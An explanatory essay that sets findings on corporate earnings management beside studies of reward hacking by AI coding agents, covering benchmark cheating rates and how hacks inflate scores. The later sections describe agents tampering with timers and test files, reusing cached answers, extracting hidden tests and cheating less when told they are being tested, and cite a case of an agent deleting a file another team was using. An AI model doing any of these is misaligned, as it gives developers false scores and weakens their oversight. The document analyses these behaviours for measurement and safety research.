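The evidence suggests that four conditions affect how managers divide their effort between operations and the books: relative cost, the order of moves, the distance to the target and the manager's time horizon. Agents in training face some of these conditions only in certain setups, but developers can change each one and observe the result.

#### Relative cost

Managers make more use of whichever method harms them less, which may not be the one that harms the firm less. For example, cancelling useful research may harm the firm more than an optimistic estimate would, but carry less risk of punishment for the manager. *Information versus Investment* (Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina, 2022) fits a model to data on firms. In that model, eliminating misreporting leads managers to distort real investment instead.

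AI agents in training also shift between methods, depending mainly on how often each one earns the reward. Suppose honest attempts at a task pass 40 percent of the time, copying the expected answers works 70 percent of the time, and editing the test file works 90 percent of the time. Training favors editing as long as some rollouts try it. If developers lock the file, copying becomes the method that earns the reward most often. To test whether agents switch to copying, developers could train two copies of the same checkpoint, one with the file locked and one with it editable, and count each kind of hack among the accepted rollouts.

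#### Order of moves

After year-end, managers can no longer change the year's operations but can still adjust accruals, so they use accruals to make up for any shortfall in operating results. An AI agent that answers in a single response, without running anything first, can't make these choices in sequence. An agent that works in many steps can run the visible tests, see which ones fail, and then decide whether to fix the program or edit the tests.

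The agent can return to the program until it submits its work or runs out of steps, so the step limit is the nearest equivalent of year-end. If the comparison holds, tampering should follow failed test runs and become more common as the steps run out. Developers could check whether the limit causes this pattern by giving a random half of the attempts more steps. Without that experiment, tampering might appear more common late in an attempt only because harder tasks take longer and lead to more of it.

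#### Distance to the target

In the fixed-target model, managers far from the target may give up on reaching it, though the survey suggests that they still prefer a small miss to a large one. A pass/fail verifier gives an AI agent a sharper target, because a near miss earns no credit.

How the number of failed tests affects an agent's hacking should depend on the hack. Copying expected answers takes more work for ten failed tests than for one, so it should be most common when a program nearly passes. Overwriting the test file takes the same work however many tests fail, so it should be at least as common on tasks where honest work has little chance of earning the reward as on near passes. Developers could test this by sorting rollouts by how many tests the program failed before the first hack and comparing how the frequency of each hack changes.

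#### Horizon

A manager who expects to stay has to deal with the consequences when accruals reverse and useful research is lost. Cohen and Zarowin cite a 1991 study by Dechow and Sloan, which found that executives cut research near the end of their tenure. In interviews, CFOs told Graham and colleagues that they hoped a growing firm's future profits would cover the reversals, but admitted that small adjustments could build up into large write-offs if business kept getting worse.

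In a typical training setup, an attempt ends when the verifier scores it, and the next one starts with fresh files. A program that will break next month gets the same reward as one that will last, so the agent is in much the same position as an executive about to leave. The policy persists across attempts, but a bad program lowers its later reward only if that reward depends on the program. Developers could create this dependence by asking the agent to add features to its own earlier code and basing the reward on the final result. Copied answers should then become less common, provided the later tests use new inputs. If the agent can also edit those tests, the longer horizon gives it another chance to tamper.

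## What stricter auditing does to the mix in firms

Auditors can challenge estimates more easily than operating decisions, so stricter auditing should first reduce accrual manipulation. *The Effect of Audit Quality on Earnings Management* (Becker et al., 1998) compared 10,379 annual results from firms with large auditors with 2,179 from firms with smaller ones. Discretionary accruals were higher at the firms with smaller auditors, by 1.5 to 2.1 percent of assets.

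For the manufacturer with $100 million of assets, the difference would be at least $1.5 million, more than twice what its manager added to accruals. Auditors probably don't cause all of it, because large and small auditors have different kinds of clients. The comparison also leaves out operations. In the fixed-target model, a manager who loses some accruals to a strict auditor makes up for them by cutting useful spending, so a researcher who measured only accruals would miss the cuts and see only an improvement.

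### Auditors who know the industry

Chi and colleagues examined both kinds of manipulation in 925 annual results from 2001 to 2008. All came from US firms with a strong motive to inflate profit. The firms had barely reached zero profit, the previous year's profit or the analysts' forecast, or they had sold new shares.

The researchers measured audit quality mainly by the local audit office's share of the audit fees that the client's industry paid in that city, since an office with a large share presumably knows the industry well. They also looked at the auditor's national share of the industry, its size, its fee and how long it had audited the client. The table converts their coefficients into differences between typical clients. All figures except the index are percentages of assets, and figures in parentheses are not statistically significant at the 10 percent level.

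| Difference in the audit | Accruals | Cash flow | Production costs | Discretionary spending | Real-activities index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local share of 71% instead of 25% | −0.9 | −1.9 | +5.5 | −5.3 | +0.44 |
| Large auditor instead of a smaller one | −1.9 | −4.1 | (+5.1) | (−4.8) | +0.51 |
| Twice the audit fee | −0.6 | −1.0 | +2.1 | −1.8 | +0.18 |
| Ten more years with the same auditor | −1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | +0.19 |

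Firms with better auditors had lower abnormal accruals but showed more signs of manipulating their operations. The auditor's national market share had no clear relation to either. The results for large auditors are weaker than those for local market share, partly because large auditors audited 96.8 percent of the sample, leaving only about 30 observations for comparison.

The direction of the difference fits a shift from manipulating accruals to manipulating operations, but the difference is too large for that shift alone to explain. A manager who replaced lost accruals dollar for dollar would need to raise profit by about 0.9 percent of assets through operations. The difference in discretionary spending alone is 5.3 percent of assets, which is more than these firms' average profit (4.5 percent of assets in the previous year). Managers can hardly have inflated profit by that much just because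 their auditor knew the industry, so some of the difference must come from the kinds of firms that have such auditors.

The measure may explain part of it. The average local share was 49 percent, so many markets must have had very few clients. An office that audits the only chemical company in a small city has a share of 100 percent, regardless of how much it knows about the chemical industry. A company far from its competitors may also run its business differently from them.

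Chi and colleagues checked for such differences by repeating the analysis on 2,979 results from firms without a clear motive to inflate. Local share still went with a higher real-activities index, but the coefficient was about a third as large (0.33 against 0.95). Pressure to meet a target cannot easily explain the smaller coefficient. The gap between the two coefficients is better evidence of a shift, since a lasting difference between companies should appear whether or not they are close to a target this year.

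The result for long-serving auditors has a simpler explanation. Companies that have kept an auditor for decades are usually old, and the standard regressions tend to misclassify old companies' low spending as manipulation. Chi and colleagues suggest that requiring firms to change auditors could reduce real activities manipulation. But in their data, companies with long-serving auditors also have lower accruals, so this requirement might bring back some accrual manipulation.

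### After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened auditing for all US public companies. It required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' accounts and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, followed 8,157 firms from 1987 to 2005. Abnormal accruals grew until the scandals of 2000 and 2001, then fell. A combined measure of real earnings management declined over the long run but was higher after the Act.

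They found the same pattern in firms that had just reached a target.

| Target just reached | Accruals before the Act (% of assets) | Accruals after | Real-activities index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero profit | 7.3 | 5.2 | −0.114 | 0.010 |
| Previous year's profit | 4.8 | 2.9 | −0.103 | 0.004 |
| Analysts' forecast | 3.2 | 2.4 | −0.087 | −0.034 |

The fall in accruals is the more convincing half of this result because it appears in all three groups and, in the full sample, is largest for accruals that raise profit. But not all large accruals in 2000 and 2001 were attempts to make a firm look better. The researchers examined 12 firms with extreme values and found that more than half had taken big charges for restructuring or for assets that had lost value.

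The rise in real activities is harder to interpret. Cohen and colleagues estimated normal operations separately for each industry and year, so their method is poorly suited to detecting a change that affected most firms at once. If every firm in an industry had cut its research by the same proportion in 2003, the lower level would have counted as normal and the regression would have shown no manipulation. Firms that had just reached a target also scored lower on the index than other firms, both before and after the Act. They should have scored higher if the index mainly measured manipulation to reach targets.

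Cohen and colleagues also found that firms with higher accruals scored lower on the index, which they interpret as substitution. But their index adds abnormal cash flow, whereas Chi and colleagues subtract it. Accruals and cash flow are partly linked automatically, so their index will tend to fall as accruals rise, even if no manager switches methods.

They do not attribute the changes to the Act alone, since investors, auditors and regulators all became more watchful after the scandals. They also say their analysis cannot show whether the overall level of earnings management changed.

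Later researchers have disagreed about the shift. In *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020) replicated the original results with mixed success, but supported many of the conclusions. The time trends depended on some research design choices, and substitution between the two methods was weaker after the Act.

*Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* (Espahbodi, Espahbodi and Kose, 2021) contradicts the original more directly. In its data from 1996 to 2018, both kinds of manipulation fell soon after the new rules. Accrual manipulation later returned to its earlier level, while real activities manipulation stayed lower. If these findings are right, the Act did not push firms into real activities manipulation, and it reduced accrual manipulation only temporarily.

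*The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* instead reports an increase in real activities manipulation that lowered firm value and that investors were slow to notice. Because the three papers use similar kinds of estimates, much of their disagreement probably comes from differences in the periods they cover and in how they define normal operations.

### Regulators' letters and repayable bonuses

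Some forms of scrutiny reach firms one at a time, which makes it easier to compare a firm with others in the same year. SEC staff review companies' filings and send comment letters asking for explanations or changes. *The Switch Up* (Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) found that accrual manipulation fell after such letters and that firms, on average, switched to real activities manipulation. The switch was weaker in firms with many institutional investors, as Zang's results would suggest.

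The SEC does not choose these firms at random. If unusual accruals attract its attention, many recipients would have had lower accruals the next year even without a letter, because extreme values seldom last. That would explain the fall in accruals but not the rise in real activities. In *An Examination of Changes in Earnings Management after Receiving SEC Comment Letters*, a summary of the research, Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues (2016) raise the possibility that firms change their behavior only when a letter concerns accounting. They warn that the switch to real activities may cost investors more in the long run than the practices the letters stopped.

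A clawback is a rule that lets a company recover a manager's bonus if the accounts behind it prove wrong. It makes accrual manipulation riskier for the manager even if the auditor stays the same. Chan and colleagues (2015) studied firms that adopted clawbacks voluntarily and found that they, too, replaced accrual manipulation with real activities manipulation, so total manipulation did not fall. The company can't use a clawback to recover a bonus earned by cancelling useful research, because the accounts correctly show the lower spending.

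Companies that voluntarily adopt a clawback may also be changing other things, such as their strategy or their chief executive. But the evidence from auditors' expertise, regulators' letters and clawbacks has different weaknesses in each case, and all three point toward a shift. Together they make the shift more credible than any one of them would alone.

### Which firms have strict auditors

Companies choose their auditors, and this choice alone can make it look as if managers switched methods. Suppose 100 managers prefer to inflate accruals and 100 prefer to cut useful spending. A strict auditor would get in the first group's way, so 70 of them hire a lenient one. The second group has little to fear from a strict auditor, and 70 of them hire one for its reputation. Strict auditors then have 30 clients that inflate accruals and 70 that cut spending, while lenient auditors have 70 and 30.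 A researcher would find less accrual manipulation and more real activities manipulation under strict auditors, although no manager had changed methods.

Sorting can also hide a shift. If well-run companies tend to hire strict auditors, their operations will look healthy on average, even if the few struggling to reach a target cut research because of the auditor. Noisy measures can also hide it, since the combined index may not rise when a firm cuts research.

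Researchers can reduce the sorting problem by following clients whose existing auditor becomes an industry specialist. These clients did not switch auditors, so their earlier years are a fairer comparison. But the auditor may have become a specialist because the local industry was growing, and that growth would also affect the clients' production and spending.

Alhadab and Clacher (2018) studied UK companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Those with large auditors showed less evidence of cutting discretionary spending but more evidence of inflating sales through operations.

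Auditors may discourage overproduction even though they can't forbid it. To check whether inventory is worth its recorded value, they have to ask why the warehouse is full, and the answer may reach the board. Large auditors may also simply attract better-managed clients.

### When investors trust the accounts more

Ewert and Wagenhofer's 2005 model gives a reason to expect tighter accounting standards to increase real activities manipulation, even by managers who have no fixed target but care about the share price. Tighter standards leave less room for accrual manipulation, so reported profit becomes more informative and investors respond more strongly to it. Each extra dollar of reported profit then raises the share price by more, even if that dollar comes from cancelling useful research.

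In the earlier linear-pay example, stricter auditing reduced accrual manipulation but left operations unchanged because the reward for each reported dollar stayed at 4. The table shows what happens if the reward increases as investors come to trust the accounts.

| Auditing | Reward per reported dollar | Accrual manipulation | Real activities manipulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
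| Strict | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Strict | 6 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Strict | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

Total inflation exceeds its original level only if the reward more than doubles. A smaller increase still produces more real activities manipulation than before. The stronger reward would also encourage real improvement, which the table leaves out. Better accounts could therefore lead to both better work and more harmful cuts.

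### When a stronger regulator weakens the audit

An auditor checks a company's accounts before publication, and a regulator may investigate them afterwards. *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2016) examines what happens when the regulator, or "enforcer", becomes more effective at no extra cost. The model covers only accrual manipulation.

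The manager decides how hard to work, which affects whether the firm's true result is good or bad. The accounting system then produces a favorable or unfavorable figure, which is sometimes wrong. A manager who sees an unfavorable figure can try to replace it with a favorable one to earn a bonus. The auditor decides how much work to do and may discover both the original figure and the true result, while the enforcer can discover only the original figure. If the enforcer finds an inflated report that the auditor cannot justify, the manager repays the bonus and the auditor pays a penalty.

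This penalty is the auditor's only reason to work hard in the model. The best level of audit effort is

audit effort = h × f × L,

where h is the chance that a favorable draft is inflated, f is the enforcer's chance of discovering the original figure, and L is the auditor's penalty relative to the cost of audit work.

Suppose a weak enforcer has a 10 percent chance of discovering an inflated figure, and managers inflate 20 percent of favorable drafts. Then h × f is 2 percent. If the enforcer's chance rises to 50 percent and managers respond by inflating only 12 percent, the product rises to 6 percent and the auditor works harder. If the chance rises to 95 percent, managers may inflate only 1 percent of favorable drafts. The product then falls to about 1 percent, and the auditor does less work than under the weak enforcer.

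Inflation keeps falling, but the lost audit work would also have caught honest mistakes, which the enforcer cannot recognize. Suppose hard work raises the chance of a good result from 20 to 80 percent, and the effort is as bad for the manager as losing 1 unit of pay. The accounts wrongly show 10 percent of good results as bad and 20 percent of bad results as good. A manager who works hard then gets a favorable figure 76 percent of the time, against 34 percent for one who doesn't. Leaving inflation aside, the bonus must be at least 1/0.42, or 2.38 units, to make hard work worthwhile. If an auditor corrected a quarter of the wrongly favorable figures, the chances of a favorable figure would be 75 and 30 percent, and a bonus of 2.22 units would be enough.

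In the model, perfect enforcement is always better for the owner than none, but an intermediate level is often better still. The published version, *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2019), keeps the central result that the enforcer and the auditor reinforce each other when enforcement is weak and can replace each other when it is strong.

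Real auditors also worry about lawsuits and inspections, and Ewert and Wagenhofer accept that these pressures would set a minimum level of audit effort even if the enforcer had deterred all inflation. The decline under strong enforcement is therefore probably smaller in practice than in the model. The decline would also matter less if the enforcer did a full second audit instead of a narrow check.

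### When inflation corrects an error

In the model, some accrual manipulation makes the accounts more accurate. If the accounting system wrongly shows a good result as bad, a manager who inflates the figure corrects it by accident. But the manager doesn't know which unfavorable figures are wrong, so inflating them also hides results that really are bad.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 800 have good results and 200 have bad ones. The accounts wrongly show 40 of the bad results as good. Managers then turn a quarter of all unfavorable figures into favorable ones, and nobody audits the figures. The effect of this manipulation depends on how many good results the accounts show as bad.

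| Good results shown as bad | Wrong reports before inflation | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong reports after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 20 | 40 | 140 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| 30% | 280 | 60 | 40 | 260 |

In the first row, the accounts report 240 results as bad, but 80 of them were good. Inflating a quarter of these figures corrects 20 errors and adds 40. In the last row, 240 of the 400 results reported as bad were good, so inflating a quarter of them corrects 60 errors and adds 40. In that row, an enforcer who stopped all inflation would increase the number of wrong reports from 260 to 280.

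The general condition is that inflation helps on average when

pα > (1 − p)(1 − β),

where p is the share of firms with good results, α is the share of good results that the accounts show as bad, and β is the share of bad results that they show as good. The left side counts the unfavorable figures that are wrong, and the right side those that are correct. Inflation therefore makes reports more accurate only when most bad news in the accounts is false.

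Accounts that poor would be of little use. In the last row, a reader who ignored them and assumed that every firm had done well would be wrong 200 times, compared with 280 for the honest accounts and 260 for the inflated ones. The ranking is the same whenever the condition holds. The result is correct but a weak argument for tolerating inflation in ordinary accounts. The argument would be stronger if managers knew which figures were wrong and corrected only those.

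In this model, expecting a more thorough audit can even lead the manager to inflate more. In the first row, a third of the unfavorable figures are wrong, so the auditor may discover that the true result was good. That evidence protects the manager's bonus from the enforcer. This protection outweighs the risk that the auditor will discover a bad result when the enforcer would otherwise catch more than two-thirds of inflated reports.

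### Whether total inflation falls

The evidence that better audits reduce accrual manipulation is fairly strong, though Espahbodi and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of new rules can fade. The evidence that managers respond with more real activities manipulation is weaker, and is most convincing for firms under pressure to reach a target. Whether total manipulation falls depends on how much of the lost profit inflation managers replace this way, and on whether the total is measured by inflated profit or by harm to the firm.

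Suppose a stricter auditor stops the manufacturer's manager from adding $600,000 to accruals, so the manager cuts useful research instead, and each dollar cut costs the firm $1.20 the next year.

| Manager's response | Change in inflated profit | Net loss to the firm from the extra cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the lower profit | −$600,000 | $0 |
| Replaces half with research cuts | −$300,000 | $60,000 |
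| Replaces all of it | $0 | $120,000 |

In the middle case, the accounts become more accurate and the firm becomes poorer. The better accounts may still be worth $60,000 to the owners, who can use them to decide whether to keep the manager and whether to invest more. Stopping managers from reporting false profits can also prevent other waste, such as the unnecessary hiring that Kedia and Philippon found at firms with suspicious accounts.

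Researchers cannot tell from existing estimates how often each case occurs. They measure accruals as a percentage of assets but usually combine real activities into an index of standard deviations, so the two cannot simply be added. This makes Chan and colleagues' finding that the total did not fall less certain than their evidence on the direction of each change. A board that hires a stricter auditor therefore has good reason to do its own review of late-year cuts in research and maintenance.

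## How much of AI agents' measured gains is real

Unlike accounting researchers, AI researchers can often score the same work with and without the inflation. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *CUDA-L1*, where they trained a language model to speed up programs for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI.

### A timer that missed part of the work

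The training used KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that each come with a working reference program. The model writes a replacement that must produce the same output in less time. The reward is based on the speedup, which is the reference program's running time divided by the replacement's. Cutting the time from 10 milliseconds to 5 is a speedup of 2.

A GPU can work through several queues of instructions, called streams, at once. KernelBench's timer timed only the main one. Some of the model's programs moved computation to a new stream, so the timer stopped while the GPU was still working. Li and colleagues found this trick in 82 of the 250 programs, and the average speedup appeared to be 18-fold. They then made the timer wait for every stream and added other safeguards to the training. The final average speedup was 3.12-fold, and the median was 1.42-fold.

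How much of the apparent gain was real depends on the unit.

| Measure of the gain | Apparent | Corrected | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speedup, minus 1 | 17 | 2.12 | 12% |
| Number of times the speed doubled | 4.2 | 1.6 | 39% |
| Time saved on a 100-millisecond program at the average speedup | 94 ms | 68 ms | 72% |

The first row is closest to what the training rewarded, and the last row matters most to someone who pays for computing time. All three splits are approximate. Because Li and colleagues changed the training as well as the timer, the two averages may cover different sets of programs.

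The 82 hacks were a third of the programs but accounted for most of the apparent gain. If the other 168 programs had an average speedup of 3.12, the 82 must have averaged about 48 to bring the overall average to 18. The median would have been much harder to inflate. If the speedups of the other 168 were distributed like those of the final programs, the median would have risen only from 1.42 to about 2.2, even with all 82 hacks ranked above every other program.

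Repeating the measurement would not have exposed the trick, because a program that hides work from the timer hides it every time. Li and colleagues describe timing each program for 30 minutes and checking any speedup above 3x on a second GPU, but these steps only reduce random error. Their abstract reports average speedups of 13.9x to 19.0x on five other kinds of GPU, compared with 17.7x on the kind used for training. If the same timer produced all these figures, their agreement shows only that the trick works on all six kinds.

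The same project also produced real improvement. In the paper's main comparison, the average speedup of the model's programs rose from 1.36 before the stage of training that rewarded speed to 3.12 after it. The 3.12 figure could still include gains from hacks that nobody has found. GitHub users, not the developers, discovered that some programs returned an empty placeholder and did the computation only after the timer had stopped, when the correctness check read the output.

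The measured speedup also depends on the reference programs used for comparison. In one setup where software automatically optimized those programs, the average speedup on complete neural networks was 1.62 instead of 2.96, and only 31 of the 50 replacements were faster. A weak comparison can therefore make progress look larger even if the agent never cheats.

### The mix of hacks in one set of submissions

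Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) counted different kinds of inflation separately in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chipmaker Nvidia. They had AI agents optimize GPU programs for 235 problems and rejected 589 submissions (14.5 percent) for reward hacking. The last row of the table shows what remains after subtracting the four main types.

| What the program did | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Closest category |
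|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less numerical precision than the problem required | 259 | 6.4% | Grader-directed output |
| Replaced the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Measurement tampering |
| Hid work on a stream the timer did not watch | 100 | 2.5% | Measurement tampering |
| Saved the answer during the correctness check and reused it during timing | 67 | 1.6% | Measurement tampering |
| Used other ways to keep work out of the timed run | 29 | 0.7% | Measurement tampering |

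A program that calculates with less precision does run faster, just as a discounted sale is a real sale, but its answer is less accurate. Some users may not mind. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision when the answer stays within tight error limits, so which submissions fall into this category depends on where they set those limits. The other 330 submissions, 56 percent of those rejected, made the program look faster without speeding up the calculation.

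The rejection rate does not measure how much the hacks would have raised the benchmark's results, because Lin and colleagues keep the fastest valid program for each problem. The agents made about 17 submissions per problem. If 14.5 percent of submissions were hacks, spread at random, 93 percent of problems would have had at least one. Hacks probably cluster on certain problems, but even a rare hack can be the program kept if it reports a very short running time. The agents also worked in rounds, and each round could build on valid programs from the one before, so an undetected hack could have spread.

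Lin and colleagues have one check that does not depend on the timer. For each problem, they estimate the shortest running time the hardware allows, based on the number of calculations required and the amount of data the hardware has to move. They investigate any program whose reported time is shorter. The check misses false times that are above this limit. If the limit is 1 millisecond and a program really takes 5, a reported time of 2 milliseconds would not be flagged.

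After the rejections, the median program closed about 63 percent of the gap between the reference program's running time and the hardware limit. The agents that submitted hundreds of hacks therefore also made large improvements that passed the checks.

### One model, three estimates

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found a much larger difference between results with and without cheating. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's main measure, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that an agent can complete half the time. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying professionals to do it. The agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Reviewers check suspicious attempts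 for reward hacking, and METR normally counts cheating as failure.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained; holding tests out doesn't prevent cheating if the agent can read them.

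| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR's highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is about 24 times its lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the trend in METR's original plot at one doubling every four months. At that rate, a 24-fold difference equals about a year and a half of progress. When METR counted cheating as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Whether OpenAI's model was an advance therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating.

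METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Its tasks take people from a few minutes to about a day, and it warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The 270-hour figure comes from extending the curve far beyond the tasks METR tested.

Scoring cheating also requires an assumption about what the agent could have done honestly. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at long tasks, with 30 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 40 cases of cheating. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30 percent, which is the right measure of the agent's ability if it cheats only when it cannot solve a task. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated gives 50 percent, which is right if it cheats equally often on tasks it can and cannot solve. Counting cheating as success gives 70 percent, which is right only if the agent could have succeeded honestly in all 40 of those attempts.

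METR used other evidence, namely benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to choose between these possibilities. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The difference is smaller for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports a time horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours when exploits count as successes. The article is AI-generated, so it is a weaker source than METR's own page. If its figures are right, cheating multiplied GPT-5.4's result by 2.3 and the later GPT-5.6 Sol's by 24. Developers therefore can't correct for cheating by taking a fixed percentage off every score.

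### When the visible score stops improving

Inflated scores can also hide progress. On *SpecBench*, the coding benchmark with visible tests of single features and held-out tests that combine them, Zhao and colleagues found that weak and strong models both scored near the maximum on the visible tests. The stronger models did much better on the held-out tests. A developer who saw only the visible scores would have concluded that the stronger models were hardly any better.

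Searching for higher scores can make an agent's work worse. In *SpecBench*, the agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines before it produced the memorizing "compiler" later in the same run.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% |
| Table of memorized answers | 97% | 0% |

The search software kept the table because it had the higher visible score. The reported result rose by 44 points while the held-out result fell by 43.

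But such deliberate exploits were rare. In a more typical case, an agent built a database that passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. The database handled each type of command separately, so it failed on a query that joined two tables and then grouped the results. A programmer who wasn't trying to game the tests could make the same mistake, so much or all of the 65-point gap may come from unintentional bugs.

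Zhao and colleagues helped separate the causes of the gap by showing agents additional tests that combined features, while leaving the held-out tests unchanged. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task. The agents could evidently make the features work together but had not done so when the visible tests did not require it. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. On those tasks, the agents more likely lacked skill than incentive. Even the database result does not prove that the agents had been gaming the tests, because they may have overlooked the requirement until the new tests drew attention to it.

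Large projects leave more room for both problems. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap exceeded by only the worst tenth of runs rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though program length explained only about a fifth of the variation. A large program has many more connections between features than a short list of visible tests can cover, and either a weak programmer or a hacker could leave the untested ones broken.

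### When agents turn to inflation

In the fixed-target model, managers inflate most readily when the target is within reach, and may give up when it is far away. AI agents often do the reverse. The developers of Kevin, another model trained to write GPU programs, reported in 2025 that reward hacking appeared when the tasks were too hard for the model.

How training assigns credit can explain this. GRPO takes each rollout's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of eight rollouts is a hack that passes. If the other seven fail, the hack's adjusted reward is 2.65. If four honest rollouts also pass, each passing rollout, including the hack, gets 0.77. GRPO therefore reinforces the hack more than three times as strongly when every honest rollout fails, and it has no honest solution to reinforce.

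ImpossibleBench (2025) is a benchmark of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so every pass is a hack. Anthropic has also tested Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview on impossible tasks. The table gives their hacking rates, as listed in *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results.

| Type of impossible task | Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that discourages hacking |
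|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer through its screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer through its screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every row, but it still hacked more than a third of the impossible coding tasks under the ordinary prompt. Telling the models not to hack reduced hacking in three of four cases. In the fourth, Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction than without it, though the difference may be due to chance.

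These rates measure agents' tendency to hack under extreme conditions and are little evidence of how much hacking inflates scores on an ordinary benchmark. If 5 percent of a benchmark's tasks were impossible and an agent hacked 37.5 percent of those, its score would rise by about 2 points. But an agent that never hacked an impossible task might still take shortcuts on tasks it could solve.

Agents and managers probably differ in this respect because many hacks, such as replacing a timing function, take an agent no more work when its program is far from good enough than when it is close. A manager far from the target, however, has to take more and riskier steps. A manager who gives up also keeps a salary and can try again next year.

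Difficulty is not the only cause. In *CUDA-L1*, a third of the programs used the timing loophole, even though the model could speed up most programs honestly. A reward for speed has no upper limit, so an agent that has honestly doubled a program's speed can still raise its reward by hiding some of the work from the timer. This is closer to linear pay, under which a manager inflates reported profit however well the business is doing.

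### Whether the newest models cheat less

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of current models on 25 scenarios, with each variant repeated five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives rates of 4.1 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

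With so few scenarios, the difference between 0.8 and 4.1 percent means little, but a difference of 50 points or more is hard to attribute to chance. The definition also covers more than score inflation. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. Most importantly, Gray Swan compared different companies' models at one date, so its results cannot show whether any company's models have improved.

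To tell how much of a measured gain is real, researchers have to give an older and a newer model the same task. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with two Anthropic models and a task that offers an obvious way to cheat. In a second version of the task, the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating rate, ordinary prompt | Cheating rate when told of the benchmark |
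|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Cheating fell on the same task, so at least some of the improvement is real. But it fell by 23 points under the ordinary prompt and by 46 when the models were told about the benchmark, so a test that made its purpose obvious would have shown twice the improvement. Auditors face the same problem with companies that behave better only when they expect an inspection.

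The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. A low cheating rate on one test also doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's test, but on a wider set of tasks Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of attempts and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed task from a public benchmark by doing an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the benchmark timed.

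Detection may also be getting harder. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that in 72 percent of hacking episodes the model wrote out a rationale for the hack. Testers who read a model's reasoning can catch many of these hacks, but only while the reasoning remains informative. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and better able to control its written reasoning. METR warned in its June test that if future models showed far less bad behavior, they might have learned to avoid detection.

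Both possibilities could be true. Fable 5.2's lower rate under the ordinary prompt is the better evidence that the newest models cheat less, because that prompt did not announce a test. There is no comparable before-and-after figure for OpenAI's models, so it is unclear how much of the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra comes from better behavior.

### False claims of success

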